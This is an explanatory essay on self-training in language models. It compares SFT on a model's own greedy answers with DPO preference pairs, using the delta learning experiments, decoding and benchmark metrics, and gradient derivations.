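# Why supervised fine-tuning on a model's own greedy outputs does not improve it while preference pairs can

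## Background: two ways to train a model on answers it wrote

Developers can train a language model further on answers it wrote, and whether this helps depends on the method. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tried two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Training the model to reproduce its own answers lowered its average benchmark score by 1.2 points, while training it to rank the same answers above a smaller model's raised the average by 0.4 points. Both runs used the same answers from the model, so the difference must come from the training method or the second set of answers.

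### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (tens of thousands of them) as the candidate for the next place. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in view:

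$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $|y|$ the number of tokens in the answer.

At each step, the model outputs a probability distribution over the next token. Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that picking a token from this distribution is a separate decision. Suppose the prompt asks whether 91 is prime, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" 0.45 as the first token. (The right answer is "No", since 91 = 7 × 13.) *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, so the first token is "Yes" every time. *Sampling* draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so about 45 runs in 100 begin with "No".

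Two adjustments can change the token probabilities before sampling. *Temperature* $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T = 0.5$ the split of 0.55 to 0.45 becomes roughly 0.60 to 0.40, and at $T = 2$ it becomes 0.53 to 0.47. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, so papers often call greedy decoding "temperature 0". *Truncation* drops the improbable tokens and rescales the rest. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

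A model's greedy answer can be less probable than another answer it could write. Say the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.55 and "No" with probability 0.45. After "Yes", the likeliest continuation has probability 0.5, while after "No" the model goes on to the factors 7 and 13 with probability 0.9. The greedy text then has probability 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, and the text that starts with "No" has 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. Greedy decoding misses the more probable text because it fixes the first token before computing the probabilities of later ones. Sampling also rarely reproduces a long greedy answer. Even if the top token had probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, a sample would match the whole greedy answer about once in 38,000 draws.

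### The two losses

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written $\theta$, so as to lower a number called the loss. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) each example consists of a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y^*$, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. In the notation of Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training examples:

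$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, is a sum over the target's tokens. It is zero only if the model gives the target probability 1. In the example above, the loss is $-\log 0.55 \approx 0.60$ if the target is "Yes" and 0.80 if it is "No". The loss does not depend on whether the target is right, so developers normally try to get correct targets by collecting answers from human experts or a stronger model. If they instead use "Yes" as the target because the model wrote it, SFT makes "Yes" more probable.

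*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs two answers to every prompt: a *chosen* answer $y_c$ and a *rejected* answer $y_r$, together called a preference pair. It also needs a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

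Each fraction measures how much training has changed the probability of one answer. It is 2 if the answer has become twice as probable as it was under the reference model, and ½ if half as probable. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues interpret that number as the probability that the chosen answer would be preferred to the rejected one under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons.

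Before the first training step the model and its reference are the same, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$ for every pair. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor.

The number $\beta$ controls how far training moves the model away from its reference. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.63, so moving further can still reduce it substantially. With $\beta = 5$, the same change reduces the loss to about 0.001, leaving almost nothing to gain from more training on that pair.

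Geng and colleagues used $\beta$ values of 5 and 10, far above 0.1, with a variant of the loss that divides each term by the number of tokens in the answer. This keeps long answers from dominating just because they contain more tokens. For an answer of 500 tokens, a $\beta$ of 5 therefore amounts to a weight of 0.01 on the logarithm of the fraction. The variant comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of openly documented models. In the *Tulu 3* team's comparison, the starting model averaged 55.7, the single run with the original DPO loss averaged 55.2, and the best length-normalised run averaged 57.3.

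### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. How the tester gets an answer out of the model is part of the measurement. A greedy answer to a given question is simply right or wrong. If the tester samples instead, there are two common measures. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single sample is right, averaged over the problems, and *pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is right. (Papers also write pass@1 when they score one greedy answer, so the label alone does not settle which method the testers used.)

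The same model can score very differently on these metrics without any change to its parameters. On the question about 91, its greedy score is 0, its pass@1 is 45%, and its pass@10 is $1 - 0.55^{10}$, or 99.7%.

To estimate pass@k, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generated more samples than they needed, $n = 200$ per problem, counted the number $c$ of correct ones, and computed

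$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ include no correct one. If 3 of 10 samples are correct, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. On HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 hand-written programming problems, its Codex model solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature also depends on $k$. For one of OpenAI's smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, since variety helps when only one sample has to be correct.

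Greedy answers tend to beat the average sample, though not always by much. In *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023), Llama-2 7B, an older Meta model, answered every test case 32 times. Its average pass rate was 12.4% lower at temperature 0.9 than with greedy decoding. But at that temperature, 1,205 of the 1,695 cases passed on some runs and failed on others, and over 84% passed at least once. So a model's greedy score can be well below the share of cases it can pass when sampled repeatedly.

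Geng and colleagues used the evaluation settings of *Tulu 3*. Five of their eight benchmarks score greedy answers: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), BigBench-Hard (general reasoning), IFEval (following precise instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (win rate against answers from GPT-4 Turbo). HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, uses pass@10 on samples at temperature 0.8, and TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test. The average score therefore mostly measures greedy answers.

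More recent work often samples answers throughout, including for scoring. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes scoring at temperature 0.6 with top-p of 0.95, and *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used temperature 0.7 and averaged 16 samples per problem on small mathematics contests. The choice between greedy and sampled scoring matters especially when a model is trained on its own answers. If the model's greedy answer to a question is already right, and it samples the right answer with probability 0.55, training that raises this probability to 0.90 raises the sampled score on that question by 35 points but leaves the greedy score unchanged.

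### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues explain the gain from preference pairs by what they call the delta learning hypothesis, "delta" being the gap in quality between the chosen and the rejected answer. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the utility of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, on whatever measure one wants to improve, and let $M$ be the model to be improved. The hypothesis is that there exist natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$, that meet two conditions:

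1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen answer is no better than what $M$ can already do, so SFT on it hurts $M$ or at best does not help.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair still carries $M$ beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

Their simplest demonstration defines utility as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter relative of the model above, wrote 5.9 on average when asked to include some. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised it to 81.1. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it (6.1). Both conditions hold here, but the model that averaged 81.1 was turning nearly every word into a heading, a "gain" no reader would want. Preference training kept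 moving the model in the direction the pairs defined, well past the point where more headings were useful.

Because it is worded as "there exist", this is a modest claim that a single convincing case would establish. Later papers tend to state it more broadly. Lee and colleagues restate it as the finding that a quality gap between two weak answers is enough to improve a stronger model. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, add the proviso that noise must not overwhelm the signal. The broad version without a proviso is false. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a counterexample in which training the stronger Qwen3-8B to prefer answers from a 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch model over those from a 3-billion-parameter one lowered its score on MuSiQue, a question-answering test, by 1.3 points. It is still an open question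 which gaps help and how common they are.

A model's own greedy answers are a borderline case for the first condition. Geng and colleagues argue that the quality of these answers equals the model's current ability by construction, so we shouldn't expect SFT on them to help. This is true if ability means the quality of the greedy answer, but less obvious if it means the model's average performance under sampling. On the question about 91, sampled answers are right 45% of the time, while the greedy answer is wrong.

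The hypothesis matters in practice because answers better than a model's own can be hard to get. Developers usually improve a model by training it on such answers, written by experts or by a stronger model. A developer with the strongest model has no stronger one to copy, and on some tasks expert answers are very expensive or do not exist. Geng and colleagues give the examples of synthesising scientific literature at doctoral level and formulating a unified theory of physics. But answers worse than the model's own are always plentiful. If pairing the model's own answers with worse ones is enough to improve it, a lack of stronger answers need not limit what it can learn.

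Someone still has to know which answer in a pair is better, at least on average, to label it. Geng and colleagues treated the larger of two related models as the better one. Anyone can check that assumption on existing benchmarks, but they would have to trust it on a task that nobody can grade.

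## The controlled experiment: one model, its own answers, three kinds of training

In a pilot study, Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from older, weaker models, and its average score fell from 63.9 to 56.1. When they instead trained the original model using DPO, with the same answers as chosen and worse ones as rejected, the score rose to 64.5. An easy explanation for the fall under SFT is that the model was learning to imitate answers worse than its own. To rule this out, they repeated the comparison with answers the model had written itself.

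### Set-up

They drew 50,000 prompts at random from the dataset that the *Tulu 3* team used for supervised fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote one greedy answer to each prompt, and so did its weaker sibling, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With these two sets of answers they trained the 8B model in three ways, starting from the same point each time:

- SFT on its own answers
- DPO with its own answers as chosen and the sibling's as rejected ("own over weaker")
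- DPO with the same pairs the other way round ("weaker over own")

Nobody graded the answers, and the 8B model's answer counts as the better one in every pair because that model averages 63.9 on benchmarks, against 57.8 for the 3B model. Some of those labels must be wrong, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, give an idea of how many. The 8B model gets 83.7% right and the 3B model 75.7%. If their mistakes were independent, only the 8B model would be right on about 20% of questions, and only the 3B model on about 12%. On the remaining two-thirds, both would be right or both wrong. The two models probably fail on many of the same questions, which would shrink both percentages but leave the difference at 8 points.

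An audit in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* supports this. Across seven pairs of models, checking whether the final answers were correct distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one in only 17.6% to 23.6% of cases, mostly because both answers were wrong. So one model can be better than another on average even when most pairs of their responses show no difference in correctness.

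For each method, Geng and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model's parameters, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Setting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates tried | 5e-6, 1e-6, 5e-7, 1e-7 | 3e-7, 1e-7, 5e-8, 1e-8 |
| Epochs | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| β | none | 5 or 10 |
| Examples per update | 256 | 32 |
| Updates per epoch (calculated) | about 195 | about 1,560 |

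These learning rates are slightly lower than those in earlier work because lower rates had done better for both methods in preliminary runs. Geng and colleagues picked the winning combination on GSM8K accuracy alone, without using the other seven benchmarks. This was sensible, because picking the best of eight runs on the full average would have inflated every method's score, but it also slightly inflates the GSM8K scores below. Without GSM8K, the average changes by −1.3 for SFT, +0.4 for own over weaker and −0.8 for weaker over own, so the pattern does not depend on GSM8K.

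### Results

Brackets show the changes from the untrained 8B model. MMLU consists of exam questions from many academic subjects.

| Benchmark | 3B sibling | 8B before training | SFT on own answers | DPO, own over weaker | DPO, weaker over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 (+0.4) | 72.0 (+0.2) | 70.9 (−0.9) |
| MATH | 39.6 | 43.0 | 42.2 (−0.8) | 43.5 (+0.5) | 42.3 (−0.7) |
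| GSM8K | 75.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 (−0.8) | 84.2 (+0.5) | 83.4 (−0.3) |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 18.7 | 24.9 | 24.3 (−0.6) | 25.7 (+0.8) | 22.9 (−2.0) |
| IFEval | 76.5 | 78.2 | 76.3 (−1.9) | 80.0 (+1.8) | 78.6 (+0.4) |
| BigBench-Hard | 61.6 | 72.7 | 72.1 (−0.6) | 71.4 (−1.3) | 72.1 (−0.6) |
| TruthfulQA | 50.6 | 55.1 | 53.4 (−1.7) | 55.6 (+0.5) | 54.6 (−0.5) |
| HumanEval+ | 76.8 | 81.6 | 78.0 (−3.6) | 82.2 (+0.6) | 80.5 (−1.1) |
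| **Average** | 57.8 | 63.9 | 62.7 (−1.2) | 64.3 (+0.4) | 63.2 (−0.7) |

SFT lowered seven of the eight scores, but by very different amounts. HumanEval+ accounts for more than a third of the net loss, and HumanEval+, IFEval and TruthfulQA together account for three-quarters. HumanEval+ is also the only benchmark here scored by pass@10, so a model whose samples had become less varied would probably lose points there.

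Perhaps the most surprising result in the table is that the model lost more from SFT on its own answers (1.2 points) than from reversed DPO, which trained it to prefer a weaker model's answers to its own (0.7 points). Poor training data therefore can't fully explain the drops. But the two runs differ in loss function, learning rate and number of updates, and without a measure of how far each one moved the model, it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the method itself.

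On GSM8K, the best of the eight SFT runs scored 82.9, against 83.7 before training. If Geng and colleagues chose the settings using the same GSM8K score that they report, every run lost at least 0.8 points, including the gentlest, a single epoch at a learning rate of 1e-7. That run should barely change the model, so a 0.8-point loss would be easier to explain as ordinary measurement error than as the result of anything the model learned.

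Training on pairs that prefer the model's own answers to weaker ones raised seven of the eight scores, mostly by less than a point. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, accounted for half of the net gain. BigBench-Hard fell by 1.3 points, more than in either of the other runs.

The table gives little support to the idea that the model gains most where it is furthest ahead of its sibling, which is where the pairs should differ most. The gap between the two models is widest on BigBench-Hard (11.1 points), the only benchmark where the score fell, and narrowest on IFEval (1.7 points), where it rose most. With eight benchmarks and changes this small, though, I would not conclude that narrow gaps are better.

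### Why the model's own answers should not help

Geng and colleagues expected no gain from SFT, because a model that learned to reproduce its own greedy answers perfectly would be as good on those prompts as before. The chosen answers in the DPO pairs were also no better than what the model already wrote, so if the DPO gain is real, it has to come from the comparison with the rejected answers.

The argument predicts that SFT will not help, but it doesn't predict a loss of 1.2 points. Geng and colleagues suggest the loss is "possibly due to overfitting on these outputs at the expense of broader ability", meaning that the model may have fitted these 50,000 answers so closely that it got worse at other things. They report no test of this, and other explanations would fit the same eight numbers.

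### Counting bold sections

Benchmark averages are a rough measure of quality, and nobody can say exactly how much better an answer from the 8B model is than one from its sibling model. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem in their bold-section experiment by measuring the number of headings, which a script can count.

They took prompts from the same *Tulu 3* dataset and added the sentence "Include bolded sections in your response." To generate the training answers, they temporarily replaced that sentence with one requiring an exact number of sections, and used a pattern-matching script to make sure the count was right. This produced 16,384 training examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote all the answers and was also the model they trained, so both the chosen and the rejected answers were its own, though it wrote them under a stricter instruction than the one used in training. They chose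 the settings on a separate validation set.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Average number of sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT lowered the model's usual count of 5.9 sections per answer when the training answers had fewer sections, and raised it when they had more. DPO with three-section answers as the chosen responses and two-section answers as the rejected ones multiplied the count by almost fourteen. In the example Geng and colleagues print, an answer about routes through a graph went from 5 headings to 89.

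In every pair, an answer with three sections beat one with two, and the model generalised from this to "more sections". No pair showed four sections beating three, let alone 89 beating 88. The DPO loss has no target count at which to stop. The reversed run also overshot, ending up at 1.1 sections when its chosen answers had two.

Like preference training, SFT can push a model beyond its examples. After training on nine-section answers, the model averaged 24.6 sections, well past anything in its training data, though a few answers with a huge number of headings may account for much of that average. The clearer difference is that only DPO raised the count using examples that were below the starting level.

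This is good evidence that a model can follow a direction past its examples, but weaker evidence that doing so improves a model in general. When quality is measured by counting headings, every extra heading counts as an improvement. Answers from an 8B and a 3B model differ in many ways, only some of which relate to quality, so pushing further along all of them could help for a while and then start to hurt. The language experiment showed no sign of the model going too far, possibly because its learning rates were lower. Choosing settings by GSM8K score would in any case have excluded a run that badly damaged the model's arithmetic.

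### What the controls rule out

DPO might improve a model for reasons unrelated to which answer is better, such as by making it more confident in general. The reversed run in the language experiment tested this: it swapped the preferred and rejected labels but kept the same prompts, answers and loss. The average fell, so the direction of the labels matters.

A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that DPO on these pairs has a general effect $g$ whichever way the labels point, and a further effect $d$ that changes sign when the labels do. Calculated from the individual scores, the changes in the average are +0.45 and −0.71, so

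$$g + d = 0.45, \qquad g - d = -0.71$$

which gives $g \approx -0.13$ and $d \approx 0.58$. On this reckoning the general effect is close to zero and the labels do the work. The calculation assumes that reversing the labels exactly reverses their effect, which need not be true. In the bold-section experiment the two directions gave +75.2 and −4.8, if only because a count can't fall below zero. The individual benchmarks are also less tidy than the average. Six of them rose with own over weaker and fell with the reverse, but IFEval rose in both runs and BigBench-Hard fell in both.

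The bold-section experiment has another control, the pairs in which both answers have three sections. DPO on these pairs left the count at 6.1, so training on three-section answers does not raise the count unless the rejected answers have fewer sections. The pairs are public, with the rest of the data, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

### Controls that are missing

The language experiment has no equivalent of those equal pairs, which is probably its biggest gap. Its chosen and rejected answers differ both in quality and in which model wrote them. A model that learns to prefer its own answers to its sibling's might be learning to prefer correct answers, or to write more like itself and less like the sibling. Reversing the pairs does not separate these possibilities, because it reverses both differences.

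Curci and colleagues show why authorship can be a strong cue. Take any feature of style, such as the use of bullet points, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of answers in which the chosen and the rejected model use it. If the two models write independently, someone who sees only this feature can guess which answer is the chosen one with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 40%, the guess is right 65% of the time, whatever the quality of the answers. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken the cue. Combining several features can make the guess far more accurate. Curci and colleagues gave a simple classifier eleven formatting features of answers to GSM8K questions and measured how often it ranked a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one. The rate was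 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where random guessing would give 50%. Geng and colleagues give no such figures for the two Llamas, so the cue may be weaker there.

A direct test would pair the 8B model's answers with those of a different model that scores about the same. If DPO on those pairs also raised the average by 0.4 points, the quality gap could not be the reason for the gain. If the average did not change, as the section count did not with equal pairs, the case for the delta learning hypothesis would be much stronger.

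The experiment also did not include SFT on the model's own *sampled* answers. The answers in the SFT run were both the model's own and greedy, and greedy answers are unlike most of what the model writes when it samples. Either property could have caused the drop. Running SFT on one sampled answer per prompt, with everything else the same, would show whether training on its own answers makes a model worse in general or only when those answers are greedy.

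Geng and colleagues also don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. They knew that seeds can matter, and in a later, larger experiment they trained their best set-up with five seeds and kept the best result, following the *Tulu 3* team. Each result here seems to come from a single run, which makes a gain of 0.4 points hard to judge. Repeats would have taken fairly little time. They estimate that DPO takes four to six hours for 100,000 pairs on one machine with H100 processors, so a run of this size would take two or three.

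Finally, the language experiment covers a single trained model, and Geng and colleagues list the small number of base models as a limitation. Later tests on other models do not fully address this. Lee and colleagues found that SFT on answers from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model made a stronger model worse. That drop has the same explanation as the one in the pilot study, that the answers came from a weaker model, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a model imitates itself.

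## Mathematical analysis: what a model's own answer can teach it

Geng and colleagues expected no gain from SFT on greedy answers because those answers are exactly as good as the model that wrote them. The usual shorthand for this is that a model's own answers carry no new signal, which can mean at least three things:

- **The average update to the parameters is zero.** This is true of answers sampled at temperature 1 and false of greedy answers.
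- **The model's preferred answer stays the same.** With greedy answers this is true on the training prompts, but it can fail on other prompts.
- **The answers hold no information about which answers are right, beyond what the model already has.** This is true, but a model can still improve if its usual decoding leaves some of its information unused.

### Sampled answers: the average update is zero

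SFT on one example moves the parameters along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in which the answer's log-probability rises fastest. If $y$ is a random draw from the model itself, at temperature 1 and without truncation, that gradient averages out to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

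The derivative of a log probability has the probability in its denominator, which cancels the probability of drawing the answer. This leaves the derivative of a sum that always equals 1, which is zero. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive this identity for single tokens and conclude that naive self-training is a fixed point, meaning that it leaves the model unchanged on average.

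For example, a model asked whether 91 is prime might answer "Yes" with probability 0.55 and "No" with probability 0.45. The model computes a score for every token, called a logit, and the token probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Training on a sampled "Yes" pushes the logit of "Yes" up by 0.45, and training on a sampled "No" pushes it down by 0.55. The average push is 0.55 × 0.45 − 0.45 × 0.55 = 0. The pushes cancel exactly because the more common an answer is, the smaller its push, and this happens whether or not the answers are good.

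The identity holds only while the model being trained is identical to the model that generated the answers, which for a fixed dataset means only at the first step. With unlimited samples this would hardly matter, because the starting model has the lowest average loss on its own samples, so later gradients would pull the model back if it moved away.

In a finite dataset, the errors don't cancel completely. A single push on the logit of "Yes" has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging over 100 draws for the same question reduces that to 0.05, but a dataset usually contains only one answer per prompt. The loss is then lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1, even though it was drawn at random. A model that trains on the same sample for many epochs can therefore memorise whichever answer was drawn, "Yes" or "No". Drawing fresh answers from the updated model at every step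 prevents this and keeps the average update at zero, but then nothing corrects the model when noise moves it.

### Greedy answers: the update is not zero

Greedy decoding always picks the same token, so there is no second draw to cancel the first. Suppose a model gives three tokens A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For a target token $a$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit $z_v$ of token $v$ is

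$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = a] - p_v$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v = a]$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for the others. With A as the target, the logits change by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 in one step of size 1. Exponentiating and rescaling gives new probabilities of about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14.

The top token is still A, but the distribution is more concentrated. Its entropy, the average of $-\log p$, has fallen from 1.03 to about 0.84 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and 1.10 nats when three are equally likely. A second step would raise A's probability to 0.78.

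Other ways of choosing the target tokens are either less random than plain sampling but more random than greedy decoding, or more random than plain sampling. The table shows the average effect of one step of size 1 on the same three tokens, with rounded values.

| How the target tokens arise | Target shares of A, B, C | Probabilities after one step | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.22 | 1.05 |
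| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Sampling from the top two tokens | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.54, 0.31, 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.56, 0.27, 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Greedy decoding | 1, 0, 0 | 0.68, 0.18, 0.14 | 0.84 |

Zhang and colleagues show for the general case that training on samples drawn below temperature 1 sharpens the model's distribution, while training on samples drawn above 1 flattens it. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) derives a matching result for a related method, which trains a model towards its own distribution at a higher temperature. The initial update is proportional to $1 - 1/T$, so it is zero at $T = 1$, and changing the temperature does not change the ranking of the tokens.

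Truncation, by contrast, gives every dropped token a target probability of zero, and training lowers that token's logit in proportion to the probability it still has. No finite logit gives a probability of zero, so the logit keeps falling, though more and more slowly. Greedy decoding is truncation to a single token, so SFT on greedy answers keeps pushing the model toward complete certainty. With unlimited temperature-1 samples, the starting model is already a stationary point of SFT.

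These calculations explain how training on unfiltered samples can change a model. Zhang and colleagues report large gains in programming from training on samples drawn with a raised temperature and truncation. They also show that these changes can vary by context. Where one token dominates, truncation mostly removes the unlikely alternatives. Where several tokens are plausible, truncation keeps them, and a temperature above 1 makes their probabilities more even. Greedy targets keep only one token in every context, even where several continuations would have worked.

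### What stays the same and what can change

When a model is trained on its own greedy answers, every target token is already the most probable one in its context, and training raises that token's logit and lowers the others. If each context had its own logits, this training could never change a greedy answer. A real network shares parameters between contexts, so its answers may shift during training. But Geng and colleagues are right that once the model has learned to reproduce the targets, its greedy answers to the training prompts are the ones it started with.

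Greedy SFT does change sampled answers to the same prompts, making them correct more often where the greedy answer is right and less often where it is wrong. In the example, one step raises the chance of sampling A from 50% to 68% and lowers the chance of sampling B from 30% to 18%. If B is the right token, pass@10 falls from 97% to 87%.

Entropy can also fall when a model is trained on answers other than its own. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Qwen model of similar size on long mathematical solutions from an outside dataset for about ten epochs. Entropy fell markedly after each epoch, which they read as possible overfitting. Greedy answers differ in that each target token is already the model's top choice, so training on them concentrates probability without correcting what the model ranks first.

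Answers to prompts outside the training set can change even under greedy decoding, because of the shared parameters. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions, and one parameter raises or lowers the logit of "Yes" on all of them. On 80% of the training questions "Yes" has a probability of 0.7, and on the rest it has 0.45. With answers sampled at temperature 1, the average push on the shared parameter is zero. With greedy answers it is

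$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.7) + 0.2 \times (0 - 0.45) = +0.15$$

One step of size 1 along this parameter raises the probability of "Yes" on a question outside the training data from 0.48 to 0.52, which changes the greedy answer from "No" to "Yes". This happens only because "Yes" was the more common greedy answer to the training questions, which is no evidence that it is right for this one.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies this kind of spillover in reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. A parameter that moves all answers the same way, such as one for format or for a preferred value, receives signal from every problem, while a parameter specific to one problem receives signal only from that problem. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and adding it back caused collapse. The spillover can also help, because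 when sharpening on some problems generalises to others, adding data may no longer cause collapse. This training method differs from SFT on greedy answers, but the shared parameters work the same way in both.

So the argument from equal quality applies to the 50,000 training prompts under greedy decoding. It is weak evidence about benchmark questions, which are different prompts, and weaker still if the benchmark is scored on sampled outputs. Benchmark scores could rise or fall without contradicting the mathematics.

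### A case with an exact solution

The effect of training on a model's own labels can be calculated in full for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The inputs $x$ are vectors of $d$ numbers from a standard normal distribution, and each has a true label of 0 or 1. A model is a vector $\theta$, which gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(\langle\theta, x\rangle)$, where $\langle\theta, x\rangle$ is the inner product. Its greedy label is 1 if $\langle\theta, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The true labels follow the same rule with an unknown vector $\theta^*$. The share of greedy labels that are wrong is then the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ divided by $\pi$ (here the number 3.14…), so accuracy depends on the direction of $\theta$ but not its length.

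As a step towards their theorem about preference pairs, Geng and colleagues prove that if a model $\theta$ assigns greedy labels $\hat{y}$, the average of label times input is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}\,x] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

They use this for labels from two teacher models. Applying it to a student that learns from its own labels takes only a few more lines. The gradient of the log-probability of a label is $(\hat{y} - \sigma(\langle\theta, x\rangle))\,x$. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for normal variables that their proof also uses, turns the average of the second part into $\theta$ times the average slope of $\sigma$. The expected update is therefore

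$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)\right] = \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lVert\theta\rVert} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma'(\langle\theta, x\rangle)\right]\right)\theta$$

This is a positive multiple of $\theta$ for every finite $\theta$, so training makes the vector longer without changing its direction. (The average slope is smaller than the first term because $\sigma$ rises gradually. They would be equal only if $\sigma$ jumped from 0 to 1 at a single point.) Starting from length 1, a step of size 1 increases the length to about 1.19. The greedy labels stay the same, so the argument applies again at the next step, and the model's greedy accuracy never changes.

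Its sampled accuracy does change. For example, if a model's greedy labels are right 80% of the time, labels sampled from its probabilities are right about 64% of the time at length 1 and about 75% at length 3. The model gains these 11 points without any information about the true labels. If its greedy labels were right only 20% of the time, the same lengthening would make its sampled labels less accurate.

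If we sample the labels from the model instead of choosing them greedily, the average of $yx$ equals the average of $\sigma(\langle\theta, x\rangle)\,x$, so the expected update is zero, as the identity for sampled answers implies.

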